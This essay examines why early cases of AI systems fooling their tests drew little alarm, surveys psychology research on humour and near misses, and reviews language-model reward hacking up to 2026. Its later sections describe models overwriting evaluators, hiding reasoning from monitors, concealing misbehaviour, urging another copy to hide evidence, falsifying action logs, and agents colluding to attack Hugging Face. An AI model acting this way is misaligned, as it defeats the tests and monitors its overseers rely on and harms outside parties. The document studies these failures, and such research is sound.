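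In the same essay, in the part that *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* reproduces, Yudkowsky attributes the reluctance to fear of "looking foolish" rather than of wasting effort. He expected no event to remove that fear for AGI. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, quoted his view that the choice was to act anyway or to wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case". In this analogy, a fooled evaluator would correspond to the smoke. Laughter at a conference talk might correspond to the two actors, since a worried listener would take it as a sign that nobody else is worried, though Yudkowsky's essay is not about such anecdotes.

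Grace, replying in September 2021, doubted that fire alarms work that way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, but the person surrounded by actors stayed put. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. She thought people usually escape danger because evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. She also found no single decisive moment in the history of other risks, such as the hole in the ozone layer.

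She thought an alarm might, among other things, supply evidence that doesn't depend on the worrier's own judgement. She compared this to a hypochondriac who is glad to have a medical instrument to point to. Krakovna's list did roughly this for one LessWrong reader by replacing the examples the reader used to make up.

Between these two essays, in 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for a definite list of "canaries", or warning signs. These were achievements, such as fully self-driving cars, that he expected well before human-level AI. A critic replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this works only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI, and that many experts expect less.

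Signals of this type have a poor record. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a question-and-answer page, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the feats that people once said would show AGI was near. It notes that people never widely agreed on any of them, and that most did not conclude AGI was imminent when machines achieved them.

These essays were mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, whereas a program that fools a test is evidence about whether people could tell a safe system from an unsafe one once it arrived. Someone could therefore have read all of the essays and still had no reason to pay particular attention to Ofria's organisms.

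### The four cases against the conditions

The table treats each position as if its author had offered it as a condition, which most of them had not.

| Condition | Ofria's organisms | Robot hand | Deleted answer key | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (Bostrom, 2014) | Unclear | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Clumsy deceiver reveals itself (after Goertzel, 2015) | Unclear | Unclear | Not met | Unclear |
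| Behaves differently when unsupervised (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017) | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Fire alarm (Yudkowsky, 2017) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Canaries (Etzioni, 2020) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Accumulating evidence (Grace, 2021) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Several of these cells are open to dispute.

- Treacherous turn, organisms: they passed in the test environment and did the unwanted thing outside it, but they didn't plan this or wait to become strong, so on a strict reading the answer is no.
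- Clumsy deceiver, organisms: Ofria caught them, but they had no values to reveal, and their next trick was harder to stop than the one he had caught.
- Clumsy deceiver, hand: OpenAI caught it too, but a policy that has only ever learned to hover isn't trying to conceal some other goal.
- Clumsy deceiver, answer key: one chance edit explains the deletion, so there was probably no attempt to be clumsy about.
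- Clumsy deceiver, CycleGAN: the researchers noticed the hidden signal, but it was too faint to see, which is the opposite of clumsy.
- Unsupervised behaviour, organisms: halting on the fixed inputs meets the condition, but doing tasks at random does not.
- Unsupervised behaviour, hand: its position depended on where the camera was, but apparently not on whether anyone was watching.
- Accumulating evidence, all four: each adds something, but Grace sets no level at which the total becomes enough, so nobody could say that a case had reached it.

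Only one of the 24 cells is a clear "met". It pairs an experiment that Ofria's team published in 2001 with a condition that DeepMind researchers described in 2017 as a research problem. The lack of a suitable stated condition therefore explains much of why no one raised an alarm before 2017. It explains less of why no one did afterwards, when a suitable description existed and some of the same people knew of both the description and the case.

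### What counts as deception

Whether the cases were deception depends on the definition. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), used one from biologists who study animal signals. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal, or the lack of one, and responds in a way that benefits the sender. The response must also be one that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, when X is false. The definition does not depend on what the sender wants or knows, so it covers a harmless fly with the markings of a wasp.

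Both cases pass. People preferred a clip that showed a hand over an object, which raised the hand's reward. Their choice would have been right if the hand had been holding the object. Ofria's test detected that a mutant was not copying itself and left it in the population. That would have been right if the mutant had been slow to copy itself.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system literally have beliefs or goals. The hand fits easily, since its human judges could hold false beliefs. The organisms fit only if a timing program can have a false belief, or if Ofria's own confusion counts. Park and colleagues include them anyway, under the label "Cheating the safety test", though Ofria's test had nothing to do with safety. They write that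 AI agents learned to play dead "in order to avoid being detected". The same list includes Meta's game-playing system CICERO, which they describe as planning a betrayal in advance, so their wording implies intent even though their definition doesn't require it.

Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues do require intent in their definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the first agent does not believe. But they infer intent and belief from behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of why it acts, so that it would have no reason to prefer the same action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if it saw that the claim was false.

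The hand comes surprisingly close to meeting this condition. If the judges would have thought it was grasping the object no matter what it did, hovering in front of the camera would have earned it no extra reward. It probably had no belief about whether it was holding the object, and lacking that belief is enough. It is unclear whether a trained policy that keeps hovering out of habit has reasons in the required sense, or whether only the training process does.

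That doubt is larger for the organisms. An individual organism runs fixed code and would halt on those inputs even if Ofria had stopped deleting organisms, so the test's outcome is not part of the reason it halts. Over many generations, however, the habit could have disappeared once the deletions stopped, because halting would no longer have helped organisms survive. If anything here had intent in Ward and colleagues' sense, it was the lineage, though it is odd to describe a lineage as lying.

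### How selection finds the test

Mutation and selection could make Ofria's organisms behave as if they knew about the test without their knowing anything. Random changes to an organism's code sometimes alter how it responds to particular input numbers. One change might make it copy itself faster, and another might make it stop copying when certain numbers arrive. A mutant with only the first change fails the test and is eliminated, while one with only the second passes but gains no advantage in the population. If an organism that already has the second change acquires the first, it passes the test and then outbreeds its neighbours.

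The resulting code amounts to "if these numbers arrive, don't copy". It contains no description of Ofria, a test, or what would happen to an organism that kept copying. The numbers mattered only because they always came with the test. Information about the test entered the population through the deletions, because every fast mutant that Ofria's system removed left more room for those that happened to stop copying at the right moment.

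Similarly, training on people's choices gave the hand a policy that exploited a camera angle, though nothing in the policy represented a camera or a person.

In the DeepMind comparison that a commenter quoted under Muehlhauser's post, the results depended on how the system learned. Black-box optimisation tended to obscure its policy and disable its off-switch. Q-learning, which estimates the value of individual actions, did neither, while Empirical SARSA disabled the switch but did not obscure its policy. A plausible reason is that scoring whole strategies by their final results also rewards them for getting past any screening along the way. Evolution scores strategies this way, so Ofria's setup was close to ideal for producing the behaviour that surprised him.

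People had tried to describe the treacherous turn in these terms before the collections appeared. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016) follows a suggestion by Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds work on AI risk, to model such arguments without "loaded concepts" such as consciousness or intentionality. In the model, an agent that wants hearts brings crystals to a shopkeeper, whose machine supplies hearts in return. The agent has a reason to trade as long as trading is its best source of hearts, and readers can follow what happens without asking what the agent is thinking.

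### The objection that these are designers' errors

A sceptic can grant all of this and answer that the cases show flaws in how the experimenters set up their tests. Ofria left the inputs fixed, OpenAI used one camera, GenProg's creators let candidate programs write to the files that held the answers, and CycleGAN's loss required information that an ordinary map doesn't contain. In each case the search procedure behaved as such procedures normally do, and the remedy was to repair or redesign the test. Goertzel made a related point when he argued that Bostrom's examples of machines fulfilling goals in horrible ways count against "certain simplistic approaches" to building AI, mainly those that give it an explicit score to maximise.

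The objection is right about where the mistakes were. The usual reply, which Krakovna and colleagues made about specifications in general, is that whether a mistake matters depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose that a fraction f of the behaviours a system might try would exploit some flaw in its test. The chance that at least one of N independent tries finds the flaw is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

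If f is one in a million, a thousand tries have a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, a million have about a 63% chance, and ten million are almost certain to find it. A test that was good enough for last year's system can therefore fail on this year's because of the same flaw, without anyone having become more careless.

This simplifies learning, since real systems don't try things at random, and a stronger search will also find more of the solutions the designer wanted. The result depends on whether those solutions score better than the ones that exploit a flaw. Switching from hovering to real grasping would not have raised the hand's score as long as both looked the same on camera. But when exploiting a flaw scores lower than doing the task properly, a stronger system may abandon the exploit and do the task. The four cases don't show how often each of these happens, because nobody ran them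 with the same test on a range of weaker and stronger systems.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Krakovna and colleagues replied differently, conceding that their problems "can be thought of as unfair to the agent", which can't see the function the researchers judge it by. They argued that such situations are likely to arise in real, safety-critical uses, and that some algorithms could find the right behaviour even from a wrong reward. If so, designers' errors are part of the normal conditions in which a system has to work, and it is fair to ask how the system behaves when they occur.

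### When intent came into the argument

If the cases had failed to qualify because they lacked intent, one would expect the earlier conditions to mention intent. Bostrom's best-known version involves "a strategic decision to play nice", but he warned against reading the idea that narrowly and gave a variant that doesn't require early pretence. The absent-supervisor problem depends only on whether behaviour changes, and intention was deliberately left out of the toy model with the crystals.

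None of the people who ran the experiments is on record as saying that a case would have been worrying if the system had intended it. They treated the behaviour as an obstacle or a flaw in a test, and fixed it or proposed a fix. The objection about intent came from readers. In 2018 MetaFilter users blamed the programmer, and in 2021 a LessWrong commenter denied that organisms without plans could make a treacherous turn. So the objection looks more like a reason given afterwards than one that kept people calm at the time. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had reason to deny that the organisms were treacherous until somebody suggested they were.

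A reason for not being alarmed can also be good even if it is given only afterwards. Behaviour that fools a test would carry over to new tests much more readily if the system had intent, or at least some internal model of the tester. Ofria's organisms had to evolve a response to each version of his test, with a great many mutants deleted along the way, and their adaptation to the fixed inputs was useless once he randomised the inputs. A system that understood what a test is could recognise a new one on first encounter, without a single failure for the experimenter to notice. Not being alarmed by the organisms because they lacked such a model was a defensible position in 2001 and in 2018, but it commits anyone who holds it to worrying more about a system that has one.

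## Experiments on humour, harmless outcomes and perceived intent

Readers' comments can't show whether humour, low stakes or a lack of intent kept anyone calm. Testing this requires changing one of these factors while holding the others constant. Psychologists have done so in experiments involving public service adverts, hurricanes and odd stories about people misbehaving. Their results are fairly informative about humour and harmlessness, less so about intent, and apply to AI anecdotes only by analogy.

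### Why a harmless wrong is funny

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed that people laugh when something seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. Play fighting is funny because it resembles an attack but is harmless. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the person doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote.

The deleted answer key qualifies on all three counts. Deleting it looks like cheating, but the program did raise its fitness score, most readers have no stake in software repair, and the deletion happened in someone else's laboratory.

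McGraw and Warren ran five experiments. In one, 66 people on a university campus read pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, a father had told his son to do whatever he wished with his remains, and the son either buried the ashes or snorted them. On average, 44% reported laughing at the versions that broke a norm and 5% at the ordinary ones. In another experiment, 73 people each read one version of the ashes story while being watched by an observer who didn't know which version they had. Of those who read about snorting, 32% smiled or laughed, compared with 8% of the others. People who could see the behaviour as both wrong and not wrong were also more likely to be amused (44%, against 13% of the rest).

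The experiment closest to the low-stakes explanation gave 36 undergraduates a story about a man who uses his pet kitten for sexual pleasure. In the harmless version the kitten purrs, and in the harmful version it whines. The harmless version amused 61% of its readers and the harmful one 28%. But regardless of version, 72% called the behaviour wrong and 94% found it disgusting.

So removing the harm made the act funnier without making it seem any less wrong. This is a problem for a simple version of the amusing-framing explanation, because someone who laughs at a case may still think something is wrong. The reader who called Krakovna's examples "great (and terrifying)" reacted as McGraw and Warren would predict. The result also suggests that amusement and low stakes aren't rival explanations, since the low stakes helped make the cases funny.

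But only 18 people read each version, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in amusement is wide, from about 3 to 64 percentage points.

The other two experiments are weaker. In one, a story about a church raffling off a large car amused 92% of people who never went to church and 62% of churchgoers, but people can't be randomly assigned to be churchgoers, so the two groups may differ in other ways. In the other, which was about remoteness, students plotted two points on a grid, either far apart or close together, and then read another unpleasant story. It amused 73% of those who had plotted distant points and 39% of those who had plotted near ones.

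That plotting exercise came from earlier work by Williams and Bargh, and its reported effect has not replicated. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance*, repeated two of the original experiments with 92 students each and found no effect in either. In one, students rated how close they felt to their families and home towns on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.36 after plotting distant points and 5.39 after plotting near ones. FORRT's *Keeping One's Distance*, a replication atlas entry, lists this attempt and one other, both as failures. Neither tested humour, and Pashler and colleagues point out that the general idea of psychological distance doesn't depend on the plotting exercise. Still, the experiment is poor evidence that remoteness made the early AI cases funny.

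### Whether a joke weakens a warning

Amusement matters here only if it makes people take a problem less seriously. McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015) tested this in *Not a Problem* by comparing matched pairs of humorous and serious public service adverts. People judged the social issue less important to solve after seeing the humorous advert. Working with a non-profit that teaches young adults about sexual health, the researchers also found that humorous adverts prompted fewer people to look for health information. The second result is more informative because it measures behaviour.

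*Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016), a dissertation that McGraw supervised, reports four studies in which humour had two opposite effects on persuasion. It made the message seem less serious, even when people didn't find the joke funny. But people liked the funnier adverts more, and adverts they liked were more persuasive. In the first two studies these effects cancelled out, and humorous adverts persuaded people about as well as serious ones.

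In the third study, 178 people saw an advert against texting while driving, and 90% of them admitted to doing it. Some had to list only reasons why the advert was serious, and the others had to list at least some reasons why it was funny. Of those who listed only serious reasons, 68% then chose to learn about apps that discourage texting at the wheel, compared with 49% of the rest. The groups were about equally likely to sign a pledge (31% and 33%). But looking for humour barely made the advert seem funnier and made people like it less, so Schiro calls her conclusions from this study "tentative at best".

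If the result is right, a comic label can make a case seem trivial even to readers who don't find it funny, and the titles in Lehman and colleagues' paper might have had this effect.

Other experiments favour humour. *Effects of Humor on Presence and Recall of Persuasive Messages* (Skalski, Tamborini and colleagues, 2009) showed people a humorous or a serious version of an advert about alcohol. People who felt more positive emotion tended to find the message more credible and to feel less reactance, the resistance people feel when told what to do. This link doesn't prove that the humorous version was more credible overall. A sceptic who dislikes talk of AI catastrophe might tolerate the same point in a funny story.

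Humour can also help a warning to spread. In *Humorous Complaining* (2015), which covers six studies of social media and online reviews, McGraw, Warren and Kan found that humour benefited complainers who wanted to warn others. A publisher's release on the research, *Humorous complaining* (PsyPost, 2015), reports that funny complaints get much more attention from other consumers, though its headline raises the question of whether they get results.

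Krakovna's view that fun helped her list is therefore compatible with the finding that jokes trivialise. A funny message may persuade a smaller share of its readers to take a problem seriously, but still persuade more people in total if it reaches enough of them. If Schiro's 68% and 49% applied to stories about AI, a funny version would need about 1.4 times as many readers as a sober one to persuade the same number of people (68 divided by 49). A funny story could easily reach that many, judging by how far the tic-tac-toe story spread. Schiro concluded that humorous adverts may be worthwhile because of their reach.

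An advert against texting at the wheel is meant to warn people of a danger and get them to do something about it, so a joke can weaken the warning. Most of the anecdotes in the collections, such as the one about Sonic passing through walls, contained no warning to weaken.

### Near misses and patched loopholes

Research on near misses is more relevant to the anecdotes' low stakes. Dillon and Tsinley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss, where only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed.

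In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures but showed only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Near-miss information made people feel safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. A reader of the collections could similarly agree that a test can be fooled without feeling any more worried about it.

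Lucky escapes also seem to reassure people outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data, published in 1978, suggesting that people who escape flood damage by luck become more willing to let their insurance lapse.

But a harmless outcome doesn't always reassure people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

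Dillon's *Close encounters*, a plain account of this research, describes two readings of a near miss, resilient and vulnerable. Suppose a tree happens to stop a mudslide before it reaches a house. On the resilient reading the house is well placed, while on the vulnerable one only the tree saved it. No one is hurt on either reading, so low stakes can't fully explain a lack of alarm. It also depends on whether people think about the harm the event could have done.

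AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a piece for workplace safety specialists, treats the two types as ways of seeing an event rather than kinds of event. It describes the research as unequivocal in showing that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them, and safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings. The case of Ofria's organisms is similar, since the people who picked it out as a warning, Armstrong and Muehlhauser, were already working on AI risk.

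However, "unequivocal" is too strong. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina, where people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm missed them. The unnecessary evacuations had little influence on what people did when Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. People also differ in their general tendency towards one reading or the other. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed with 298 online respondents. Their answers helped to predict how they responded to a new near-miss scenario.

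Tinsley and colleagues restrict the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depend on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. Finding and patching a loophole is more like a rescue, so it doesn't quite fit their definition. The resilient reading is more reasonable here because a researcher's skill did prevent the bad result. In most of the cases, no disaster was imminent either.

The distinction is still useful for comparing ways of telling a case. Lehman and colleagues give Ofria's experiment a resilient ending, in which he wins the fight against his organisms. A vulnerable version could use the same facts but stress that if he had looked only at his test, the results would have continued to look fine.

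Which reading is right depends on something that the anecdotes leave out, namely how often researchers notice when a test has been fooled. Suppose they notice a fraction d of such cases. For every F cases they find, they can expect to have missed about

F(1 − d)/d.

The copy of Krakovna's list contains 12 cases of evaluator fooling. If researchers notice nine in ten such cases, they would have missed only one or two. If they notice half, they would have missed 12, and if they notice one in five, 48. Nobody has measured the fraction they notice, so we can't tell whether the 12 cases should reassure or disturb us.

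The vulnerable reading also takes more imagination in these cases than it does for a hurricane. Anyone can picture the storm turning a few miles earlier. If Ofria had never noticed his organisms' trick, he would probably have drawn a mistaken conclusion about mutation rates. To see danger in that, a reader has to imagine a different, more capable system fooling a test that people's safety depends on. Krakovna and colleagues tried to supply this step for simulator bugs with their imagined traffic system.

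The low stakes may have mattered mainly because no harm was close enough for people to picture, so they didn't weigh it up. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

### Deliberate and mindless hazards

The experiments above didn't vary intent or compare a machine with a person who did the same thing. They do put some limits on the no-intent explanation, because they show that people can worry about a hazard that has no intent. People who see a hurricane or mudslide as a disaster that almost happened take precautions.

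A defender of the explanation could answer that people already know what a hurricane can do. Many arguments about dangerous AI involve a system working against its operators, so it is reasonable to want evidence that systems can do that.

Intent doesn't always cause alarm either. The man in the kitten story acts deliberately in both versions, yet people's amusement depended on whether the kitten minded. But McGraw and Warren also cite earlier research suggesting that tickling and play fighting rarely make anyone laugh if the aggressor seems serious or untrustworthy. An intention to do harm seems to spoil the joke, though it may be funnier when someone means to play a trick.

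The funniest passages in the collections are often those that make the systems sound most purposeful, with "clever" organisms and a "rogue" program. If readers stayed calm because they saw no intent, this wording should have worried them. Perhaps purposeful language makes a harmless case funnier and a dangerous one more frightening. If so, an experiment that varied intent alone could miss both effects.

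### One case told three ways

A direct test would present the same case to different readers as comedy, a bug report or a safety incident, then measure how much risk they saw. The robot hand case is a good choice because it takes only a few sentences to explain. The three versions might look like this.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Comedy | A robot hand had to pick up an object, and found an easier job. It hovered in front of the camera and took the credit. The judges fell for it until the researchers drew some lines in the scene. |
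| Bug report | The judges saw the scene from one camera angle and could not estimate depth. They gave high ratings to a hand that was between the camera and the object. The researchers added white lines as a depth cue. |
| Safety incident | People approved a robot's grasp that had never taken place, because they saw it from only one angle. The researchers added white lines for this task. Other systems that people judge from a limited view could mislead them in the same way. |

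The bug report separates the effect of humour from the effect of a missing warning. If the comedy produced less concern than the bug report, humour would be the likely cause. If the two produced equal concern and the safety incident produced more, the missing warning would matter more than the jokes. A fourth version, the comedy with the incident's last sentence added, would show whether a joke weakens a warning about AI in the way it seems to weaken one about health.

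Each version could also be worded in two ways, saying that the hand either "pretended" or "appeared" to grasp the object, which is how Krakovna's list and OpenAI's announcement differ. Comparing the eight resulting groups would show whether purposeful language has a different effect when it comes with a warning.

Readers should rate separately how likely such a failure is in a more capable system and how bad it would be, because Dillon and Tinsley found that people can feel safer without changing their estimate of the odds. Readers should also be given a chance to act, such as choosing whether to read more about testing AI systems. The researchers could measure reach by showing other people only the headlines and recording which version they open.

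Such a study would have to be much larger than McGraw and Warren's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

people. For a small difference of 0.2, that is 392 in each group. Because every participant counts towards all the main comparisons (comic or sober, warning or none, "pretended" or "appeared"), about 800 people would be enough for those. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, by the same 0.2, takes four times as many. With 18 people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9, which is very large for a change of wording.

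Even a large study couldn't recruit readers like those of 2018, who had heard much less about AI systems misbehaving. People who read a story because a researcher pays them may also respond differently from people who get it from a friend. The experimenters could partly address these problems by recruiting both AI safety researchers and members of the public, and asking everyone beforehand how worried they already were. If the safety researchers' ratings differed little between versions of the story, that would support the explanation that they had expected such cases all along.

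## The same behaviour in language models, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has run such a study, but events since late 2024 allow a rougher comparison. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to game their tests much as Ofria's organisms and the robot hand had. Companies now use these models as agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and writing code. Many are also reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read those steps for signs of a plan, which they could not do with an organism 50 instructions long. If people were calm about the early cases because the stakes were low or the systems lacked intent, the newer cases should have worried them more.

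### METR's tests of o3

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sometimes before their release, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in 2025. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming among people who work on language models. Much of the paper concerns o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that METR tested on programming and machine learning research.

METR describes three examples. In the first, o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. It submitted code that returned the answer the scoring program had already worked out, and that stopped the program from timing it properly. In the second, it made every comparison with the correct answer come out as a match. In the third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success. All three are evaluator fooling rather than ordinary loopholes, because a perfect instrument would have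 caught them. They closely resemble the deleted answer key.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

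These rates depend on how much METR caught. It compared two detection methods on a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One picked out unusually high scores for a person to inspect, and the other had a language model read the runs. Both methods found the same two cases, the reading model found two more, and the high scores led to one more. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one method finds a cases, the other finds b, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

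ab/m,

which here is 4 × 3/2 = 6. On that estimate, checking high scores alone would have caught half the cases. The calculation isn't METR's and the numbers are tiny. It also comes out too low if both methods miss the same subtle cases. But for the early anecdotes there is no estimate of the detection rate at all, and METR itself warned that its counts might be far too low.

The evidence of intent is much better than in the early cases. METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics routine followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its behaviour was fine. METR also tried different wordings of one task, running each 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review published by MIRI, reprints the results.

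| Addition to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 80% stretches from about 58% to 92%, so the differences between rows mean little. But o3 cheated in most runs whatever METR told it. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do the same tasks, although they had a financial reason to score well and easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

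METR contrasts o3 with the boat in CoastRunners. The boat's agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. This supports the no-intent explanation, and METR was worried about the newer cases, so it had no motive to dismiss the subject. But the contrast is sharper because METR chose an ordinary loophole to represent the past, rather than Ofria's organisms.

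METR had evidence that o3 knew it was cheating, but still called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)". o3 described its methods openly, and anyone who looked could usually tell when its code didn't work. METR was more worried about what might follow if training rewarded this behaviour, or if developers punished only the cheating they could detect.

### What training does to cheating

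Three months earlier, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, had quoted reasoning from models planning to trick their tests during training. One passage ends "Let's hack." Rogero reports that when developers use a monitor of this reasoning in the training signal, models can learn to disguise it while they continue hacking. Ofria's deletions had a similar effect on his organisms.

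*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found, in Rogero's account, that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. None of the early cases had suggested this. Training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. "Inoculation prompting" was more successful. It tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is at least following instructions. Nobody understands well why this works.

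When the robot arm flipped its Lego brick, the damage was limited to the stacking task, and the team could correct the reward. But if learning to cheat on one task makes a model behave worse on others, fixing the test may not undo the worse behaviour elsewhere, even when the original cheating was harmless.

The early cases also did not show whether stronger systems cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) came closer to answering this question in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. They tested four pairs of models, and in each pair the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning.

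The second model cheated more in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers think this may be because many training tasks involve code. They also note that some of the less-trained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

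In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a set of articles, but the file for one of them was empty. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary for the empty file. The check measured the format correctly, so this was technically a loophole, but the summary would have deceived anyone who relied on it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit the setting, or letting it report that it was stuck, substantially reduced the cheating but didn't end it. This result is more encouraging than METR's with o3. In their chain of thought, the more heavily trained models more often mentioned things that would help them cheat, but the researchers caution that the other models may have noticed the same things without writing them down. A written plan is better evidence of intent than a robot hand's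 movements, but it doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

Other studies give mixed results on the trend. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested models on *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems designed to measure cheating. They found no significant change over time, and models that solved more of the problems generally cheated less, but they couldn't rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheat more and one that found the reverse. He is more confident that cheating methods have become more sophisticated, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' argument that better algorithms find more intricate ways around a specification.

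### A model that METR could not measure

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test set has over 100 coding tasks, and the longest take a person about a day.

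GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. It sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
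| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures ignores that the model could have done some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The highest resulting estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the estimates a robust measurement.

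In the early cases, an experimenter who discovered the trick could repair the test and measure again. METR knew about much of the cheating but still couldn't get a reliable number, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The stakes were higher than in any of the early cases because METR was trying to judge whether a commercial model was capable enough to be dangerous.

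METR also found some of this reassuring. OpenAI had shared internal incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, and at least one in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

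The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. If a model cheats in a fraction c of its runs and the monitors catch a fraction d of those, the developer sees cheating in a fraction

c × d

of runs. A model that cheats in 10% of runs with 90% detection shows a rate of 9%. One that cheats in 20% of runs with 20% detection shows 4%, and looks safer. Ofria had faced the same problem when his organisms looked slow in the test. A sceptic could complain that this leaves the developer in trouble whether the figure rises or falls. METR's answer is that test results alone can't settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

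### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents involved had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

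The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Unlike Ofria's organisms, these agents reasoned about their evaluator in detail.

The investigators acknowledged that some activity was missing from their data. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to cover and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But they had far more evidence about what the agents under investigation were trying to do than anyone had about the robot hand. One investigator, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

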